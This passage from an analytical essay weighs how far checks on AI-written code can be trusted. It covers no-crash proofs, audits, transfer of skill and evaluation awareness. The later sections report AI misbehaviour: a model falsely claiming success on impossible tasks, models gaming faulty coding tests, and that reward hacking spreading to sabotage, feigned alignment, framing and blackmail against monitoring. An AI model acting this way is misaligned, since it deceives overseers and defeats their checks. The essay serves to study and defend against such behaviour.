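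The theorems cover single-threaded, statically linked programs and assume a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out errors caused by thread timing, code loaded at run time or faulty hardware, or errors in library code that the entry point doesn't reach. A test that returned immediately for inputs over 4 KB would still yield a true theorem for all inputs under 64 MB, but for inputs over 4 KB the theorem would show only that returning immediately is safe. People therefore still have to validate a specification derived from a test.

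The largest omission is wrong behaviour that causes no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. One example, reported in Help Net Security, is a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, firmware for a security component inside chips. The flaw could make the component run unverified firmware, a serious breach even if it runs without error.

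A fuzz test can cover some of these bugs if its author adds assertions, because a failed assertion counts as unsafe. For example, an assertion that a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed would become a theorem about every file under the limit. The researchers also proved stronger properties in a few cases. According to OpenNET, they showed that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format.

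They also had a model write a Rust interpreter for part of Python and a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To check that description, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. This approach uses a proof to connect the new program to the description and differential testing to connect the description to the reference implementation.

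People who sell other kinds of assurance are more cautious. Inc. Russia quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft, a verification company, warn that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security. All three have a commercial interest in the question, but the no-crash theorems illustrate Andronick and Klein's point. Readers who see a library described as "verified" may assume that much more has been proved than that it doesn't crash.

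### Where one oracle ends and the next begins

Suppose the photo-sharing service uses all of these methods. It reads its policies from a text file, decides each request with a Cedar-style authorizer, and has one heavily used routine that a superoptimizer has shortened.

| Part of the service | Oracle | What an acceptance covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reader | No-crash proof | Every file under 64 MB | Whether the reader understood the file correctly |
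| Model of the authorizer | Proof of its properties | Every request | Whether the properties are the right ones |
| Production authorizer | Differential testing against the model | The requests tried, and a statistical bound for similar ones | Requests that the generator rarely or never produces |
| Shortened routine | Equivalence proof | Every input | Bugs in the original routine |
| Network and storage code | Ordinary tests | The cases tried | Everything else |
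| The policies themselves | Review by a person | What the reviewer thinks to check | Access that nobody meant to grant |

Suppose the policy reader skips the last policy if the file doesn't end with a line break, and that policy is the one that forbids suspended accounts. The reader doesn't crash, so its proof is still valid. The authorizer receives only the permit policy and correctly allows a suspended employee's request, as does the model when given the same incomplete data. Every oracle in the table that examines code can accept its part, even though the service shows the photo to the suspended employee.

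The error is in the connection between two parts. Suppose one proof guarantees that the reader's output satisfies a condition $Q$, while the proof about the authorizer requires its input to satisfy a condition $P$. The two proofs combine only if $Q \Rightarrow P$, which neither establishes. The same error can occur with very simple parts. We can prove that a reader that turns an empty file into an empty array never crashes, and that a maximum function is correct for every non-empty array. A program that passes the reader's output to the maximum function fails on an empty file, although both theorems are true.

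Cedar's validation theorem covers only data that conforms to the declared types. If the storage code returns text where the policy expects a number, evaluation may stop with an error. Some component has to check incoming data, but neither the validator nor the storage system is responsible for that check unless someone assigns it.

The no-crash method proves a weak property, but one proof covers the whole program from the entry point onwards, so it would expose the maximum function's failure on an empty file. Properties such as Cedar's are much more informative, but their proofs cover only the model. Neither kind of proof would catch the error caused by the missing line break, which involves no crash and lies outside the authorizer. A test that runs from the policy text to the decision would catch it if the file lacked the final line break. So would an assertion in the reader's fuzz test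 that the reader returns as many policies as the file contains, provided that the assertion counts them by another method.

Over time, the parts can also end up covering different versions of the system. In this service, the proofs might concern a Lean model from March and a RISC-V build from April, while customers run an x86 build from June. Differential testing is easy to repeat after each change, since the generator and the model already exist. Some projects replace the comparison with a proof, as Category Labs did when it proved its C++ balance check equivalent to the model. Every change to either side may then require repairs to the proof. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has to be conservative about updating a cryptographic library that it has formally verified, because the reviews take so long.

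## Whether trust earned on strong oracles extends to weaker ones

The photo-sharing service's network and storage code has only ordinary tests. Suppose the agent that wrote it also wrote a hundred other components, and proofs later showed that all of them meet their specifications. Someone might then trust the network and storage code too, believing either that its tests rarely accept a wrong program or that the agent rarely writes one. The first belief is about the weak oracle and the second is about the generator, so they need different evidence.

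### Auditing a weak oracle with a strong one

Where both oracles apply, developers can use the strong one to measure how often the weak one is wrong. Suppose a test suite has accepted 10,000 programs that also have formal specifications. The developers choose 300 at random and try to prove each one correct. If all 300 are correct, the $3/n$ bound puts the share of wrong programs among the 10,000 below about 1% with 95% confidence.

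Another way to get this result is to ask how easily 100 wrong programs could escape. The audit picks each program with probability 3%, so a wrong one escapes with probability 97%. The probability that all 100 escape is about

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

A clean audit would be even less likely if more than 100 programs were wrong. If the audit finds three wrong programs, the bound rises to about 2.6%, or 260 programs. At about $1.35 per proof, the VeriContest average, the audit would cost around $400, compared with $13,500 for proving all 10,000 programs.

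Suppose the prover proves 285 programs in the sample correct and fails to settle the other 15. Leaving those out would be a mistake, because programs that are hard to prove correct may also be more likely to be wrong. The cautious choice is to count all 15 as wrong, which raises the bound to between 7% and 8%. A person can then examine the 15 and lower the bound if some turn out to be correct.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on the model and the tasks as well as the test suite. A new model therefore needs a new audit even if the tests stay the same, and so does a model that has trained on those tests since its last audit.

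### Tasks the audit can't reach

Suppose the developers also have 5,000 programs with no formal specification, such as screen layouts. These have passed weaker checks, but none of them could have been in the sample. If $e_s$ is the share of wrong programs among those with specifications and $e_u$ the share among the rest, the overall share is

$$\frac{10{,}000\,e_s + 5{,}000\,e_u}{15{,}000}$$

The audit limits $e_s$ to about 1% but allows any value of $e_u$ from 0 to 100%, so up to 34% of all the programs could be wrong. A larger audit would barely lower this limit, which would still be 33% even if the developers proved all 10,000 programs correct.

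There is also reason to expect $e_u$ to be higher than $e_s$. A task usually has a formal specification because someone could say exactly what they wanted, and such tasks are also easier to test and for a generator to understand. In the hospital monitor, the function that finds the largest reading has a two-line specification, while the screen that has to make a tired nurse notice the reading has no such specification.

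Sometimes a strong oracle is available but expensive. The developers could then pay experts to write specifications for a random sample of 300 of the 5,000 programs. The sample has to be random because choosing the tasks that are easiest to specify would again leave the hard ones unexamined. If the experts could specify only 240 of the 300, the audit would still provide no evidence about the kind of task that the other 60 represent. Any confidence about those tasks would have to come from an argument about the generator.

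### The argument from a track record

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine this kind of argument in a more difficult setting, where AI agents do research on making AI safe and much of the work has no clear standard of success. They say that training on an easier task helps only if performance on it reliably indicates performance on the real one. Both that link and the performance itself must then survive the move from training to actual use. Applied to programs, the argument goes like this:

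1. The generator writes correct programs when a strong oracle checks them.
2. Tasks without a strong oracle need the same abilities.
3. The generator works the same way when no strong check will follow.
4. Therefore, it also writes correct programs for tasks without a strong oracle.

A generator's record under a strong oracle can easily overstate its reliability. Suppose half of a generator's candidates are correct and the developers release only those with a proof. Every released program meets its specification because the proof requirement filters out the incorrect candidates. On a task without that filter, half of the generator's programs will be wrong.

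Feedback from the verifier also inflates the generator's track record. Claude Opus 5.5 solved far more of the long Verus problems after seeing error messages than on its first attempt, and an agent designing a screen gets no comparable feedback. A fair record would count only the generator's first submissions, including those the oracle rejected.

The resemblance between the tasks is harder to establish. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. They suggest experimenting on substitutes with known answers, such as tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. For code, one team could hide the formal specifications of some tasks and have a second team check the programs by weaker means. The first team could then use the specifications to see how many errors the second team had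 missed. This would show how the generator and the weak checks perform together, but only for tasks that somebody had managed to specify.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Researchers have tested the related question of whether models trained where supervision is good also do well where it is poor or absent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, with the aim of drawing out abilities the stronger model already has. The stronger model's answers should differ from the supervisor's when the supervisor is wrong. For example, a model trained on tests in which every array contains a positive number should still write a maximum function that works for [−1].

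*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical limits on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. The supervisor must be accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and training too long on its labels makes the stronger model copy its mistakes.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studies a case closer to this one, in which people can supply reliable answers for easy tasks but may have none for hard ones. In weak-to-strong training, people do have answers for the hard tasks, but those answers are unreliable.

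Early results were encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compares a model's accuracy on hard questions after no training ($A_0$), after training on easy questions ($A_{\text{easy}}$) and after training on hard ones ($A_{\text{hard}}$). Easy training often achieved 70% to 100% of the possible gain:

$$\frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_0}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_0}$$

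If training on hard questions raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, for instance, training on easy ones would raise it to between 54% and 60%. The benefit seemed to shrink once the gap in difficulty was large enough. The experiments also needed hard questions with reliable human answers, so they couldn't include questions with no reliable answer.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked more closely and found much less transfer. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. Their method assumes that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

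$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Researchers sorted the problems in each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, using a scale on which a model has an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. They trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit faded as the gap grew in either direction, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Success on hard problems therefore didn't guarantee success on easy ones.

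Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated transfer partly because they relied on people's ideas of difficulty. Measures such as school grade or question length had little connection with how hard the questions were for models. A "hard" set chosen by people may therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model. A person's impression is also poor evidence that a programming task without a specification is "no harder" than the ones an agent has already solved.

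The study used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, trained them by imitation and included no coding benchmarks, so it doesn't show that a modern coding agent would lose its skill in the same way. But its results mean that developers have to test for transfer rather than assume it.

### Training with rewards that a program can check

Most coding agents now learn by reinforcement, for which the evidence of transfer is better. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most gains in mathematics didn't carry over to other fields. To find out why, they trained one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics questions in different ways. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the model's average on four tests of conversation, common sense and following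 instructions from 45.7 to 53.2. Imitating a stronger model's worked solutions lowered the average to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the style of solution. Reinforcement learning also raised the score on a coding benchmark from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it.

How a model learns therefore matters as much as what it learns. But 60% of the improvement across the four tests came from the one on conversational question answering, while the instruction-following score rose by less than a point. The researchers could score all four tests because the answers were known.

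In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included requests with no single right answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of 5,000 prompts, varying the prompts and the reward. A verifier compared the final answer with a known one, while a reward model trained on people's preferences scored the whole reply.

| Reward and prompts | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
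|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Verifier, mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Reward model, mathematics | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Reward model, conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training with checkable rewards greatly improved performance on open-ended requests, but the model still scored 15 points below one trained directly for those requests. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from a wider range of subjects, scored only 65.0.

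The open-ended scores come from a language model judge, which is itself a weak oracle. It might share some of the reward model's biases, which would exaggerate the advantage of preference training. Length and formatting don't explain the gap, though, because the scores adjusted for both were still 77.0 and 62.8.

Results with program verifiers are similarly mixed. Ma and colleagues tested their trained models on three sets of tasks not used in training. When the models only had to write the proof for a finished program, the gain was 15.5 points on tasks much like the training ones, 13.3 on a different kind of task with the same verifier, and 3.6 when both the language and the verifier were new. When the models had to write the program too, the gains were 24.5, 13.7 and 19.4 points, so the size of the gain doesn't depend only on how familiar the tasks are.

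A more direct test is whether better proofs come with better patches to real projects. In the run without a separate proof-writing model, the share of complete proofs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%. The share of patches that passed the projects' tests rose from 62.4% to 68.8% at best, but it showed no clear upward trend during training, even though passing those tests was part of the reward. With the proof-writing model, both shares rose clearly. Skill at proving a formal model of a change is therefore related to skill at making the change, but one can improve without the other.

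The startup Axiom says its system learned from mathematical proofs and then scored highly on a standard test of code verification, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Axiom had just raised $200 million to pursue code verification. If this is right, the skill transferred from one strongly checked task to another, which is little evidence about tasks that have no such check.

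### Whether a generator behaves differently when unchecked

A skill that carries over helps only if the generator uses it. Researchers call a model evaluation-aware if it can tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

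*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model's recognition that it is being tested could distort a measurement in either direction. The model might behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it recognises a simulation with no real consequences.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, though. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites a study that found models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being tested. These findings make a large, general difference in behaviour unlikely, but a developer still has to check the particular model and task.

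One way to check whether a model is aware of being tested is to look for remarks about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model made such remarks at similar rates in safety tests and in real use, except in one set of tests. It adds that a model may be aware without saying so.

A coding agent often has a much plainer clue in the task itself. It can expect a prover to check the result if the task includes a formal specification, but not if the task is to rearrange a web page. A developer could test the effect of this expectation directly by giving an agent similar tasks, telling it in half of them that a prover will check the result, and then running the prover on all of them. Detecting a small difference would take a large experiment, with about 2,300 programs in each half for an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 2%.

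The agent's own account of its work can't replace such a check. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

### How exploiting tests spread to other misconduct

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of transfer in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave models hints about how to exploit faulty coding tests, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded those exploits. The models learned the exploits, and their behaviour also changed in situations unrelated to coding tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study and repeats its main experiment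 on another model.

The most reliable remedy was an inoculation prompt, an instruction given during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to exploit them, but it didn't develop the wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to act like a cheater in general when it cheats against its instructions, and that with permission it learns only how to pass these tests.

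Jose and Stastny used Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B and 103 contest problems whose tests they had changed to require wrong outputs, as in ImpossibleBench. They measured misconduct as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and two came from invented office scenarios in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced.

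The misconduct scores rose as the models began to exploit the tests. They didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to exploit them or where the researchers had repaired the tests. By the end of training, the models that had learned the exploits used them almost every time. Those with the inoculation prompt did too, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never exploited a test.

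This replication used only one model and one training environment, and language models did the scoring. Another replication, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts on the models it tested. The evidence that misconduct spreads is therefore stronger than the evidence that inoculation prompts help.

Even where the remedy works, the model still exploits faulty tests, so its programs aren't made correct. Repairing the tests prevented both problems in this experiment. This is a reason to train with the strongest available oracle, even if the model will mostly do work that no strong oracle can check.

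Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described exploiting tests as a helpful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of the practice, even when challenged. But after it learned to exploit the tests, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The model's stated attitudes had wrongly predicted how further training would change it.

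*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that training a model to have a particular character didn't stop it from learning to exploit coding tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for misconduct can hide it until something in the context triggers it. If so, a model with a good record in one setting could still behave badly in another.

All of a generator's training matters when judging its track record. A model could have a perfect record on programs with proofs and still have learned to exploit faulty tests elsewhere in its training. How far such behavior spreads is unsettled. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studied models that could edit their own tests, calls the spread of exploits beyond code an open question.

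### Strong checks without notice

Developers can strengthen the argument by rechecking randomly chosen programs and keeping the selection hidden from the generator. If the generator can't predict which programs will be checked, its behaviour on the checked programs is a fair sample of its behaviour on similar unchecked ones.

Checks are hard to keep unpredictable when the generator can read them in a formal specification. One solution is to have someone else write the specification and show the generator only the English description, which is all it would see on any other task. Ma and colleagues similarly hid part of their checking. When a model had to supply the proof for a finished program, the verifier also tested whether the model's proof established intermediate facts from a reference proof that the model never saw.

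Random checks can also discourage exploits during training, but the penalty has to reflect how rare they are. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 unless a strong check catches it, and the developers check 3% of programs. With a penalty of $L$ for being caught, the exploit earns on average

$$0.97 - 0.03L$$

This is negative only if the penalty $L$ is above about 32. A smaller penalty would leave the exploit more rewarding than an honest failure, which scores 0. The strong oracle must also detect the exploit, or training will favour exploits it can't detect.

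Unannounced checks help establish that the generator behaves consistently, but they provide no evidence about tasks that no strong oracle can check, because those tasks are still missing from the sample.

### Limiting the harm an error can do

Another response is to accept that some programs will be wrong and restrict where they run. If 100 of 10,000 programs are wrong and each error costs $100 to put right, the total is $10,000, which may be less than the cost of better checking. If each error could cost $1 million, the same audit result is unacceptable. Here is how a hospital might apply this to a function that finds a patient's highest reading:

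| Use | Likely harm from an error | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's private chart | A wrong figure that the researcher can recalculate | Ordinary tests |
| A daily summary for the ward | A misleading report, which staff can compare with the original readings | Tests, a second program and a person's review |
| A bedside alarm | A missed emergency | A proof of the function, tests of the whole device and trials with nurses |

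For this to work, the hospital has to estimate the harm correctly and enforce the limits. Someone might copy the function from the researcher's chart into the alarm because it is convenient. Requiring a proof for all alarm software would prevent this better than a note in the documentation. The program's permissions matter too, because a charting program that can write to patient records can do more harm than its purpose suggests.

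Developers can also release a program gradually, watch for failures and restore the old version if necessary. If the first users run it $n$ times without a reported failure, the $3/n$ bound applies only if the monitoring notices every failure. If it notices each one with probability $d$, the bound becomes

$$\theta \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

If 30,000 uses pass without a reported failure, the failure rate would be below 1 in 10,000 if monitoring catches every failure, but only below 1 in 1,000 if it catches a tenth of them. Crashes are easy to notice, but a wrong number that looks reasonable may go unreported for years. If $d$, the share of failures noticed, is close to zero, a long period without reports is almost no evidence of a low failure rate.

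Inputs can also change after the release, so monitoring has to continue for as long as they can change. Suppose a weather service in a cold country starts using the maximum function that begins from 0 in July, to find each day's highest temperature in Celsius. The function will be right every day until winter. On the first day that stays below freezing, it will report a high of 0, and every station that uses it will make the same mistake.

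Going back to the old version only works if it still runs and can read any data the new one has written. It also can't undo every consequence. If a photo-sharing service exposes a private photo, for example, restoring the old version won't make strangers forget it. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about AI safety research. In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but relying on this isn't a safe way to learn whether a system is dangerous if the first mistake could be catastrophic. When an error would be both severe and irreversible, developers need the evidence before release.

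### Rewriting the task

The most reliable response is to change the task so that a strong oracle applies, as Anthropic and Theorem did when they turned fuzz tests into theorems. Developers can often do this for part of a program. In the hospital monitor, they could move all the calculations into one small module, prove it correct and leave as little logic as possible in the display code. Less code would then depend on the weak checks.

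The rewritten task has to keep what mattered in the original. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended requests into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark during training. But choosing the better of two essays isn't the same as writing a good one, and someone or something still has to decide which option is right.

The formal models that Ma and colleagues used have a similar weakness, because a patch can fail the project's tests even when the proof about the model is valid. To address this, developers need either a proof that connects the model to the patch or enough differential testing to limit how often the two behave differently.

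Some requirements cannot be rewritten at all. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper, "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct". The reporters' example was a social media service, which has to cope with the behaviour of millions of people. Its developers could still prove that a private message reaches only the people its sender chose, which would leave them more time to judge how people use the service.
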